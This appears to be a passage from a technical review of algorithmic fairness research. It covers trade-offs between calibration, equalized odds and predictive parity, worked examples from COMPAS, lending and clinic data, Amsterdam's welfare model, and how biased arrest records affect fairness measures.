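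The groups are within 5 points of each other on all three criteria that Bell and colleagues consider, but the gap among unflagged people is 15 points. This fourth gap, which is included in the version of Elzayn and Goldin's identity for flags, matters to anyone who relies on the absence of a flag. For example, a judge who releases unflagged defendants would take a much greater risk with those in group a.

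### A test on real records

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and census records from the United States. They defined 32 cases, each pairing an outcome with a characteristic such as sex, race or parents' education. In each case they asked whether they could select a given number of people so that 70% of those selected had the outcome and all three rates were similar across groups. They counted rates as similar if one group's rate was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the other's.

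In 29 of the 32 cases, the conflicting criteria could be nearly met together for at least some numbers of people selected. In 15 cases, this was possible for every number tested. The three failures were Ukrainian-language exams by sex, German exams by urban or rural home, and loans by education. Low base rates made it harder to meet the criteria together. In the German exams, 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome, and no selection worked. For travel times in the census data, the gap in base rates between racial groups was slightly wider, but the rates were closer to 50%, and selections of up to 55% of people worked.

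This experiment shows less than the count of 29 suggests, because the computer chose people using their actual outcomes. A real lender does not know who will default, and its information may not be enough to pick the right people. Bell and colleagues argue that a suitable model must exist because a function could list the people to select, but such a function would be useless for new applicants. They leave open how to find a model that works.

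Short lists also make it too easy to pass the test for false negative rates. If a programme finds 3% of the women who have a disease and 9% of the men, its false negative rates are 97% and 91%. The ratio is 1.07, well within the limits, though a man with the disease is three times as likely to be found. A similar gap must have occurred in the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease. By Chouldechova's identity, any selection that met the limits would find women with diabetes at most about a third as often as men with diabetes. Bell and colleagues count the diabetes data as a success for selections of 5% to 10% of patients.

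### Adjusting the scores of a trained model

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, start from a model that someone has already trained. They sort its scores into bins and calculate, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. The computer looks for the smallest total movement that keeps three gaps within chosen tolerances:

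- for demographic parity, the gap in the share of each group in a bin
- for equalized odds, the same gap among people with the outcome, and among people without it
- for predictive parity, the gap in the share of people in a bin who have the outcome.

Every bin has to meet the tolerances, and people in a higher bin must have the outcome at least as often as people in a lower one. Predictive parity makes the problem hard to solve because it involves ratios of unknown quantities. Hsu and colleagues reformulate the problem so that standard software can find a solution close to the global optimum.

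They compared their method with that of Pleiss and colleagues on census data about poverty. The gaps are for the worst bin, in percentage points, on data that the computer had not used to choose the adjustments:

| | Original model | Pleiss and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| Demographic parity gap | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Equalized odds gap | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
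| Predictive parity gap | 14.7 | 41.5 | 15.5 |

The new method roughly halved two of the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not reduce the third. All three gaps fell in further tests, where Hsu and colleagues calculated the average effect of the random moves instead of making one random draw. For example, on census data about commuting, the predictive parity gap fell from 17.4 to 14.8 points, and the other two fell by about a third.

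Arithmetic partly explains the large remaining gap in predictive parity. If both groups had the same share of people in every bin, the gap in outcome rates, averaged over the bins, would equal the gap in base rates, so at least one bin would have a gap at least that large. Hsu and colleagues say that their definitions avoid the strict trade-offs of the original theorem because the definitions count outcomes instead of adding up scores. Demographic parity and predictive parity still conflict under these definitions, because that conflict follows from counting outcomes alone.

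The other gaps look small partly because each covers only one bin. Hsu and colleagues used 50 bins in their main comparison of solution methods. If a court flagged everyone in the top ten of those bins, a one-point gap in each would add up to a ten-point gap.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

A model that comes close to meeting a fairness criterion in testing can still miss it in use. MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports described such a case in 2025, involving Smart Check, a model Amsterdam had developed to select welfare applications for further investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western migration background more often than others. The developers tried to equalize the rates of wrongful flags by *reweighting*, which means giving some past cases more influence than others in training. In tests, this largely removed the disparity.

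The city then ran a live pilot in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam abandoned the project. The pilot shows that reweighting past cases guarantees nothing about new applicants, who may differ from people the city investigated before. It is not evidence that the criteria conflict, since the model missed the target its developers had chosen.

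### Limits on ratios of risk

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, measures unfairness by the ratio of two groups' average costs, where the cost might be an error, a delay or a financial loss. Suppose one group makes up a share w of the population, and even the best possible rule has an average cost of m for its members. Let ρ be everyone else's average cost divided by the group's. Than proves that the average cost for the whole population is at least

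ρ·m if ρ ≤ 1, and (1 − w)·ρ·m if ρ > 1

For example, suppose a fifth of patients have a condition that doctors misdiagnose at least 30% of the time, and doctors could misdiagnose other patients only 10% of the time. The overall error rate could then be 14%. Equal error rates (ρ = 1) would require doctors to misdiagnose the other patients at least 30% of the time too, raising the overall rate to at least 30%.

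Than proves the same bound for a restricted class of models, where m is the lowest loss any model in the class can achieve for the group. The remedy may then be a better model or more informative features. Even with unlimited data, a simple model might do badly for a group whose symptoms differ from everyone else's, while a more flexible one would do well.

Accuracy and equal error rates conflict only when one group's outcomes are harder to predict than the other's. If the lowest achievable misdiagnosis rate is 30% for both groups of patients, the most accurate rule also gives them equal error rates. Than's conclusion that any rule is "either bad or unfair" is therefore too strong.

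The theorem also establishes nothing about the criteria in the COMPAS dispute, though Than presents false positive and false negative rates as special cases. Flagging nobody reduces the false positive rate to zero in every group, and flagging everybody does the same for the false negative rate. The lowest possible cost is therefore zero, and so is the bound. Than's cost function for false negatives also measures missed reoffenders as a share of the whole group rather than of its reoffenders. When base rates differ, equalizing one of these shares across groups leaves the other unequal.

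Another of Than's theorems shows that, even when a perfect rule exists, for any method of learning from limited data there is some population that makes the expected ratio at least 1/4. To avoid dividing by very small numbers, Than replaces the group's cost with a floor, c, whenever the cost is lower than c. But perfect equality is a ratio of 1, so a ratio of at least 1/4 is no evidence of unfairness.

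Than also claims that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, but the argument does not show that fairness makes learning harder. Than argues that the worst-case error is at least (1 − w)c/4, so a demanding choice of c keeps errors high. But this bound holds for every value of c at once, including c = 1, and for learning methods with no fairness requirement. It restates the familiar fact that no method can learn every possible pattern from limited data.

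### Changing the base rates

All these bounds take people's behaviour as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) consider people who choose how to act based partly on the consequences of being flagged. Suppose a tool flags 70% of businesses that break a safety rule and 20% of those that comply. Complying lowers the chance of a fine by 50 percentage points, so a $200 fine gives each business a $100 incentive to comply. If compliance is more expensive for one group of businesses, a smaller share of that group will comply.

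Penn and Patty propose first equalizing the tool's error rates, by randomly changing some of its decisions, and then adjusting each group's fine until both groups comply equally often. Base rates are then equal, so the tool satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. But two businesses with the same flag may pay different fines. Penn and Patty do not recommend unequal fines in general, and they show that equal fines can sometimes also produce equal behaviour. They want institutions to recognize penalties as part of the design. The approach can work only for outcomes that people can choose, so it would not help with a test for diabetes.

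### Choosing the tolerance

Whether a gap is small depends on how one measures it. For example, suppose there are two groups of a million people each, and 2% of the first and 1% of the second commit benefit fraud. In each group, a tool catches half of the fraudsters, and a quarter of the people it flags are guilty.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Commit fraud | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 |
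| Wrongly flagged | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| False positive rate | 3.1% | 1.5% |

The tool has equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for the two groups, and its false positive rates differ by only about 1.5 points, so it passes a test with a 5-point tolerance. Yet an innocent person in group a is twice as likely to come under suspicion as one in group b. If group a had group b's false positive rate, about 15,000 fewer innocent people in group a would face an investigation.

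Bell and colleagues were aware of this problem. They give the example of false positive rates of 0.2% and 4%, which are within 5 percentage points of each other although one is 20 times the other. They therefore used ratios for their real datasets, although they used differences when counting possible combinations. Ratios can also mislead. If one group's error rate is one in a million and another's is five in a million, few people would object to the fivefold difference, and Than's floor is meant to discount such cases. The ratio also depends on whether it compares the people a programme finds or those it misses, as in the diabetes data. A regulator could require both a small difference and a moderate ratio, and ask for the number of people affected.

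Bell and colleagues recommend that organisations set the tolerance in advance, after consulting experts and the people whom the decisions affect. Hsu and colleagues instead describe a developer calculating many combinations of accuracy and fairness, then picking one. Seeing the options first can prevent a committee from demanding something impossible, but it also allows a company to choose whatever tolerance its model already meets. An outside body could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which gaps matter and how large they may be, and by requiring the company to explain any exception.

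The tolerance must also be large enough to check with the available data. Suppose an auditor has records of 200 harmless people from each group, and the tool's true false positive rate is 20% in both. The measured rates will differ by more than 5 points about one time in five by chance. With 5,000 harmless people in each group, a difference that large would almost never occur. A small minority may never provide enough records for a strict test, so an auditor who finds no clear violation may have too little data to detect one.

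## Which criteria can be met exactly together

Some of the conflicting criteria can hold exactly if the decision-maker gives up others. The simplest case is equalized odds, which can be satisfied whatever the base rates if the decision-maker can randomize decisions and treat groups differently.

### Equalized odds by lottery

Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by changing only the output of a finished tool. Suppose a court knows nothing about defendants except their race and whether COMPAS flagged them. Plot the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of reoffenders flagged on the vertical axis. In ProPublica's data, four simple rules give these points, in percentages:

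| Rule | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Follow COMPAS | (45, 72) | (23, 52) |
| Do the opposite of COMPAS | (55, 28) | (77, 48) |
| Flag everybody | (100, 100) | (100, 100) |

The court can reach any point in the four-sided shape with these corners by choosing at random which rule to apply to each person. The two groups' shapes always overlap, because both contain the diagonal from (0, 0) to (100, 100), which the court can reach by ignoring COMPAS and flagging everyone with the same probability. If COMPAS is better than chance in both groups, the shapes also overlap above the diagonal.

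In this case, the upper edges of the shapes cross at about (38, 62). To reach that point, the court randomly unflags about one in seven flagged black defendants and randomly flags almost one in five unflagged white defendants. Both error rates are then the same for the two groups, but the false positive rate for white defendants has risen from 23% to 38%. The positive predictive value is still 63% for black defendants, because removing flags at random doesn't change how often the remaining flags are correct. For white defendants, it falls from 59% to 51%.

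With a full range of scores, each threshold gives a point on the plot, and together the points form the group's *ROC curve*. The court can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal by using a lottery between two thresholds. Equalized odds requires a point that both groups can reach, so the court's best options lie on whichever curve is lower. Equal opportunity only requires the two groups' points to be at the same height, so one threshold per group is enough, without a lottery.

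Hardt and colleagues estimated what meeting the criteria would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. They counted people as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late in paying any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and it profits most by setting a separate score threshold for each group.

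| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The lender loses more than twice as much profit under equalized odds as under equal opportunity, because equalized odds prevents it from using the scores' greater accuracy for white borrowers. These figures do not describe a real lender's losses, because Hardt and colleagues chose a broad measure of default to make the differences between criteria easier to see. The chance of default on a single new loan was much lower.

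### Calibration with one equal cost

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep probability calibration and require only one measure of error to be equal across groups. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score for people with the outcome. A developer can equalize either rate or a weighted sum of the two.

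For calibrated scores, the group's base rate fixes the ratio between the two costs, so a change that raises one also raises the other. If the developer cannot improve the scores of the group with the higher cost, the only option is to make the other group's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by choosing a random share α of the better-off group and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because a random sample of the group has the outcome at the base rate. The required share is

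α = (other group's cost − current cost) / (cost if everyone gets the base rate − current cost)

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 with base rates of 40% and 20%, reoffenders score 0.55 on average in the first group and 0.5125 in the second, so the false negative costs are 0.45 and 0.4875. Giving everyone in the first group a score of 0.4 would raise its cost by 0.15, to 0.60. Equalizing the costs requires an increase of 0.0375, so the developer needs to withhold information about 0.0375/0.15, or 25%, of the first group.

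| Score in the first group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 people, 28 reoffend | 30 people, 21 reoffend |
| 0.4 | – | 25 people, 10 reoffend |
| 0.2 | 60 people, 12 reoffend | 45 people, 9 reoffend |

Reoffenders' average score is now 0.5125 in both groups. Only the first group is harmed, and nobody in the second group gains. Among the first group's non-reoffenders, twelve people's scores rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and three people's fall from 0.7 to 0.4. The average score of all non-reoffenders in the first group rises from 0.30 to 0.325, while the second group's is still 0.12. Pleiss and colleagues object to making one group worse off and to choosing at random who is harmed. A different method might spread the harm more evenly within the group, but no calibrated score with the required false negative cost can have a lower false positive cost.

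Equalizing the false positive costs is impossible in this example, because the second group's average would have to rise to 0.30, above its base rate of 0.20. Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle in the COMPAS data, where matching black defendants' false positive cost would require scores for white defendants that were worse than uninformative.

They tested only false positives, so their conclusion that calibration is incompatible with any error-rate constraint on these data is too broad. The average distance between score and outcome also fits their definition of a cost, and it could be made equal across groups. But to equalize it, a developer who started from calibrated scores based on ProPublica's flags would have to withhold information about well over half of the white defendants.

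Pleiss and colleagues also prove that calibrated scores cannot equalize two different costs unless prediction is perfect. The proof assumes that each cost weights the two kinds of error the same way in both groups. But the paper allows weights that depend on the base rate p, and with such weights the theorem can fail. For example, for any calibrated score, the false negative cost multiplied by p/(1−p) equals the false positive cost, so equalizing this weighted cost also equalizes the false positive cost.

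### Calibrated scores with equal error rates for decisions

A court may want calibrated scores but need equal error rates across groups only in its decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that this combination is often possible, even with a single cut-off for everyone. The impossibility theorems apply both criteria to the same output, either a score or a flag. A score contains more information than the flag derived from it, so people above the cut-off can have higher scores in one group than in the other. This difference allows the scores to be calibrated while the flags satisfy equalized odds.

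Reich and Vijaykumar first show which decisions could come from applying a cut-off of c to calibrated scores. In every group, the outcome rate must be at least c among flagged people and below c among unflagged people. This is necessary because calibrated scores average at least c among flagged people and less than c among unflagged people. It is also sufficient because the developer can set each person's score to the outcome rate among people in the same group with the same flag.

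The lottery that equalized error rates in the COMPAS data meets this condition for some cut-offs. After the lottery, the calibrated scores are:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Unflagged | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Every score is correct as a probability, and if a court flags everyone with a score of at least 0.45, both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 38%.

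For the general condition, let f be the shared false positive rate and t the shared proportion of reoffenders flagged. Let β_L and β_H be the odds of the outcome, p/(1−p), in the groups with the lower and higher base rates. Calibrated scores and equal error rates are compatible if and only if both groups can reach some point (f, t) at which

t/f ≥ c / (β_L(1−c)) and (1−f)/(1−t) > β_H(1−c)/c

The first inequality ensures that flags are correct often enough in the group with the lower base rate, and the second ensures that unflagged people in the other group are safe enough. (If the court flags nobody, only the second applies, and if it flags everybody, only the first does.)

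The condition is easy to meet when the cut-off is not between the two base rates. The court can flag nobody if the cut-off is above both, or everybody if it is below both, but these rules are useless. When the cut-off is between the base rates, both groups' ROC curves must pass above the point where the two inequalities become equalities. With base rates of 51% and 39% and a cut-off of 0.45, that point is about (43, 55), and the COMPAS curves for both groups pass well above it.

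Predictive values remain unequal, at 63% and 51% in this example. The scores also conceal information. A white defendant from a set with a 29% reoffending rate gets a score of 0.51 if the lottery flags him, because the developer has mixed him with riskier people. The redlining bank could turn away good borrowers with calibrated scores in the same way. The method also depends on the cut-off. If a judge used 0.6 instead of 0.45, all the flagged black defendants would still be flagged, but none of the white defendants would be. Reich and Vijaykumar can protect against small differences in the cut-off by keeping all scores out of an interval around it, but this makes the scores less accurate.

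Their full method starts from detailed scores instead of flags. It finds the least harmful pair of error rates that the groups can share, then changes the scores as little as possible, measured by mean squared difference, to produce those rates. On the COMPAS data, it removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

They also simulated a lender, using a national survey to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Here they required only equal opportunity between people with and without education beyond secondary school.

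| Scores | Lender's loss | Creditworthy people approved, more educated | Creditworthy people approved, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no constraint | 0.517 | 80% | 66% |
| All data, calibrated, equal opportunity | 0.532 | 73% | 73% |
| Limited data, no constraint | 0.591 | 60% | 52% |

Once equal opportunity was required, also requiring calibration did not increase the lender's loss. Reich and Vijaykumar present the last row as the result of leaving out sensitive features. But they kept only about 800 of more than 2,000 variables, so the row also reflects the effect of removing much other information.

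### When people respond to the rule

As described earlier, Penn and Patty reconcile equalized odds and predictive parity by adjusting penalties until the groups' base rates are equal. In their model, each person has a private cost of complying with a rule. The designer cannot observe or change these costs, but controls how the tool makes decisions and the *stakes*, r, which are the value to a person of a favourable decision over an unfavourable one. If people who comply get a favourable decision with probability t and others get one with probability f, a person complies when

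cost ≤ r(t − f)

The base rate of compliance is therefore the share of group members whose costs are below r(t − f). Penn and Patty prove that the designer can equalize the base rates of any two groups without reducing compliance in either. In their simplest construction, decisions about members of the group that already complies more have no consequences.

The same stakes for both groups are enough if some level of r(t − f) makes the same share of each group comply. Penn and Patty give three examples in which costs follow bell curves, where a negative cost means a person would comply anyway.

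| Costs in group X (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in group Y (mean, standard deviation) | Compliance without stakes, X and Y | Compliance with suitable equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | Never equal |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | 84% in both |
| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 50%, 84% | 16% in both |

In the first example, complying is a greater burden throughout group Y, so only higher stakes for that group can close the gap. In the second, strong incentives bring both groups up to 84%. In the third, the stakes must be negative, which means the institution in effect rewards people for breaking the rule.

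The second example is the most attractive, but it works only if a favourable decision has one particular value. If t − f is 0.5, the decision must be worth exactly 4 units of cost, because any other value leaves the groups with different base rates. Institutions usually have other reasons for the size of a fine or benefit, such as the seriousness of the offence, and these may justify a different amount.

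### When places are limited

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study decisions such as which patients get a scarce specialist appointment. If predictions are calibrated, a clinic can add up the scores above any threshold to estimate how many cases it would find in each group. It can then choose group thresholds that satisfy equal opportunity without collecting new outcomes. The scores remain calibrated because only the thresholds change.

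The loss can be very large if the clinic knows much more about one group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, 100 people in each group have a disease, and the clinic has 100 appointments. In group A, the clinic can identify 100 people who each have an 80% risk. It has no useful information about group B, so it estimates everyone's risk there at 10%.

| Rule | Appointments for A | Appointments for B | Expected cases found |
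|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most cases | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Equal opportunity | 11 | 89 | 18 |

Equal opportunity requires the clinic to find as many cases in group B as in group A, so most appointments must go where they are least likely to find a case. In the credit data of Hardt and colleagues, equal opportunity lost much less than demographic parity, but here it loses more. The loss has no upper limit. For example, if the disease affected 1% of each group and there were 10 appointments, the clinic could find 8 cases by giving them all to people in group A with an 80% risk, but only about 0.2 under equal opportunity.

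Bachmat and Livni Navon propose comparing the cases found in each group with the most the clinic could find by giving that group every appointment. In the first example, those maximums are 80 and 10. Giving each group 50 appointments finds half of each, or 45 cases in all. Under this criterion, *achievable equal opportunity*, a clinic serving m groups can always find at least 1/m of the unconstrained total. One way is to draw a group at random and give it every appointment. On average, this finds 1/m of each group's maximum, and the unconstrained rule finds no more than that maximum in any group.

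They also adapt *proportional fairness*, which maximizes the size-weighted sum of the logarithms of the groups' success rates. This rule also gives each group 50 appointments in the example. For two groups of equal size, it finds at least half as many cases as the unconstrained rule, apart from calibration error. For groups of different sizes, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the dominant group, so the guarantee is weak if the clinic has good information only about a small minority.

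### Reducing harm with one threshold

The remedies that Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest for a court with a single threshold (better information, a higher threshold or community supervision) can reduce the harm of wrongful detention without equalizing error rates. Take two groups of 100 defendants with these risks of violent crime:

| Risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 10 |
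| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 40 | 70 |

A court that considers detention as harmful as 0.4 crimes detains everyone with a risk of at least 40%. In the second row of the next table, new information shows that half of the people rated at 50% have a risk of 80% and the other half a risk of 20%. In the last row, the court puts the people rated at 50% under community supervision, which prevents half of their crimes.

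| Policy | Harmless people jailed in A | Harmless people jailed in B | Expected crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 75 (16%) | 11 |
| Better information | 8 of 60 (13%) | 4 of 75 (5%) | 17 |
| Threshold of 60% | 4 of 60 (7%) | 2 of 75 (3%) | 41 |
| Supervision at 50% | 4 of 60 (7%) | 2 of 75 (3%) | 26 |

Each policy jails far fewer harmless people in both groups. The gap between the groups' jailing rates for harmless people also shrinks, from 24 percentage points to 8 or 4 depending on the policy, but a harmless member of group A is still 2.5 times as likely to go to jail as one in group B.

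Better information leads to six more crimes but spares 30 people from jail, which is worthwhile if detaining one person is as bad as 0.4 crimes. But it can raise false positive rates. If everyone in a group seemed to have a 30% risk, the court would jail nobody. If it then learned that some of them had a 50% risk, it would jail them, including some who would not reoffend. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) cites work that attributes some discrimination to differences in how well a system predicts for each group, and recommends collecting more data. In Broward County the scores separated reoffenders from others about equally well for black and white defendants, so the court would need better information about everyone.

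The higher threshold keeps 60 people out of jail but leads to 30 more crimes. By the court's own estimate, detaining those 60 people does only as much harm as 24 crimes, so the higher threshold does more harm overall. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the court had underestimated the harm of detention.

Supervision leads to 15 more crimes than the original rule. If it is a quarter as harmful as detention, it is still worthwhile overall, because it reduces the harm to the 60 people involved by the equivalent of 18 crimes. But 20 harmless people in group A and 10 in group B remain under supervision. When a milder measure is available, a court may also use it on people it would otherwise have released.

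Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite two trials with encouraging results. In Philadelphia, a risk assessment tool reduced the burden on parolees without significantly increasing reoffending. In Virginia, researchers chose pretrial agencies at random to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial, and those released were less risky on average than those released by other agencies.

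## What changes when the recorded outcomes are biased

Calibration, error rates and the best threshold depend on an outcome, and in criminal justice the recorded outcome is usually an arrest. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a tool can meet a fairness criterion when measured against arrests but fail it when measured against crimes, or the reverse. Friedler and colleagues would call this structural bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel call it label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They recommend looking for outcomes that are easier to measure accurately, and doubt that fairness criteria can generally make up for inaccurately measured ones.

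### Errors in the predictors

Corbett-Davies and Goel contrast label bias with *feature bias*, which is error in the information used to make a prediction. Suppose two men from different groups have each made ten drug sales. Police detect 20% of sales by the first man's group and 10% of sales by the second's, so the first man has two arrests and the second has one. A model that ignores group membership will rate the first man as riskier, though their behaviour was the same.

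If the outcome is recorded accurately, a developer can correct for the difference in arrest records by modelling the groups separately. Two arrests in the first group indicate about the same risk as one in the second, so the fitted model gives each arrest less weight in the first group. This requires using group membership, which blinding forbids. Separate models also can't restore information missing from sparse records, which make it harder to distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

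### The same tool judged by arrests and by offences

When labels are biased, modelling groups separately can make matters worse. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each. In both groups, 200 people have a 60% risk of offending and 800 have a 10% risk, so 20% of each group offend. Police arrest every offender in group B but only half of the offenders in group A, whatever their risk. The recorded base rates are then 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

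A tool that flags the 200 riskiest people in each group has these results:

| | Group A, by offences | Group A, by arrests | Group B, by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The tool satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity when judged by actual offences. But an auditor who has only arrest records would conclude that it is biased against group A, because it seems to flag more non-offenders in that group and its flags seem half as reliable as in the other group. Only the false negative rate is unaffected, because police miss the same share of flagged and unflagged offenders.

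Now suppose a developer trains a model to predict arrests, with group membership as an input. The model gives the riskier people a score of 0.3 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and everyone else 0.05 in group A and 0.1 in group B. These scores are calibrated as probabilities of arrest, but in group A they are half the true risk of offending. If a court flags everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it flags 200 people in group B and nobody in group A. The common threshold treats equally dangerous people differently, and the false negative rates for actual offending are 100% in group A and 40% in group B.

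If the model did not use group membership, it would give the riskier people in both groups a score of 0.45 and everyone else 0.075. These scores are miscalibrated for arrests. Each score corresponds to the same offence rate in both groups, though that rate is higher than the score.

### How biased arrest records are

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that tools should predict arrests for violent crime, because those arrests are less racially biased than drug arrests. They cite Ramchand and others, who found that minorities who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes. For violent crime, they cite the victims' reports described earlier and Skeem and Lowenkamp's observation that racial differences in arrests are also consistent with people's own reports of offending.

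Later evidence suggests that violent-crime arrests have biases of their own. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as black or white. These are the shares that led to an arrest:

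| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

This is the opposite of the pattern for drug crimes. If it held everywhere, arrest records for violent crime would understate offending by black people relative to white people.

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from differences between places. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area, with similar rates for black and white offenders within each area. Memphis accounts for 51% of the state's simple assaults by black offenders but 5% of those by white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest police may put less effort into less serious crimes against black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Either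 way, a tool trained on arrests from the whole state could underestimate the risk of violence in Memphis.

The study leaves out unreported crimes, and some police agencies may not record incidents that don't lead to an arrest. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race varied by sample and sometimes reversed direction. Their data therefore give reason to doubt that arrests measure violent offending accurately, but they don't provide a correction.

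In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how unrecorded crime affects four risk tools, none of which uses race directly. They compared black and white people in Harris County, Texas, of the same sex and with similar ages and arrest records. The black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences of each type lead to an arrest in each group, and added simulated unrecorded offences to people's histories. Among people with similar histories of offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11%.

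The gap grew because people in a group with a higher arrest rate are arrested more often for the same number of offences. The estimate applies national arrest rates to one county and combines violence with drug offences and drink-driving, so it doesn't show that arrests for violence are biased against black people.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that arrest is a biased measure of reoffending. The paper's estimate of racial bias in the COMPAS data matches its estimate of bias in arrests. This suggests that biased arrests caused the bias in the data but, as the paper notes, does not prove it.

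### Choosing a criterion for each worldview

Yeom and Tschantz connect beliefs about bias in the records to the choice of fairness criterion, using exact versions of the two worldviews. Let Y be the recorded outcome and Y′ the true one. Under exact WAE, Y′ is independent of group membership, and under exact WYSIWYG, Y′ = Y for everyone. They say that a worldview supports a criterion if two conditions are met whenever the worldview holds. Models that meet the criterion must not amplify disparity (widen the true gap between groups), and every perfectly accurate model must meet the criterion. By the results described earlier, WAE supports demographic parity and WYSIWYG supports equalized odds. In the example of groups A and B, WAE holds for offending, so this test favours demographic parity.

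Neither worldview supports predictive parity, which places almost no limit on how much flagging rates can differ between groups. A tool could flag 99% of group B and 1% of group A and still satisfy predictive parity on the arrest records, if about 20% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people in each group have an arrest.

Yeom and Tschantz also show that overestimating α, the fraction of a recorded gap that is real, allows a model to amplify disparity, while underestimating it limits accuracy, just as demographic parity does when the groups really differ. They present their tests as ways to detect possible discrimination that needs further investigation.

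The right worldview also depends on what the decision-maker wants to predict. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, consider tools that identify students who need help. They accept that grading is biased but still choose WYSIWYG, because a student's earlier grades help determine the final average. This makes sense if a college wants to predict final grades, but if it wants to know who has understood the material, the bias in grades is label bias.

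### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for biased records without anyone having to measure the bias. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this for equal opportunity, which here means that a tool must flag the same share of people with a recorded positive outcome in each group. They make strong assumptions:

- The best rule flags the same share of both groups.
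- Even the best rule is wrong about a share η of people. This share is below one half, and is the same in both groups and for flagged and unflagged people.
- The records are accurate for one group. In the other, which makes up a share r of the population, a share ν of positive outcomes appear as negative, chosen at random.
- The developer has unlimited data and can use a different rule for each group.

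The first two assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates. Under these assumptions, the most accurate rule on the biased records that satisfies equal opportunity is also the most accurate rule for true outcomes, provided that

2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

The best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records because the mislabelling affects flagged and unflagged people alike. The inequality means that more than half of the people the rule flags have a recorded positive outcome. Otherwise, flagging nobody would produce fewer errors on the records and also satisfy equal opportunity. If the group with biased records makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the inequality holds as long as some of that group's positive outcomes are recorded correctly.

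Errors are not uniform in the example of groups A and B, but the same reasoning applies. With equal-sized groups, only 45% of the people whom the best rule flags have an arrest, so the constraint leads the developer to flag nobody. If group B instead has 3,000 members, the share is 52.5% and the constraint works:

| Rule with the fewest errors on the arrest records | Errors judged by arrests | Errors judged by offences |
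|---|---|---|
| No constraint (flags only the riskiest fifth of B) | 580 | 680 |
| Equal opportunity (flags the riskiest fifth of both groups) | 660 | 640 |

An evaluation based on arrests would count the constraint as a loss of accuracy, even though it prevents 40 errors. But if the arrest records were accurate, the same constraint would cause 80 more errors. A developer who relies on Blum and Stangl's result therefore has to assume that the groups are alike, because the result doesn't help find out whether they are.

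Equalized odds does not recover the best rule under this kind of bias, because that rule has unequal false positive rates on the biased records. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity does not recover it either, but their argument applies only when some people are missing from the data. Mislabelling alone does not change how many people a rule flags, so the best rule still satisfies demographic parity, and the same inequality guarantees that it is selected.

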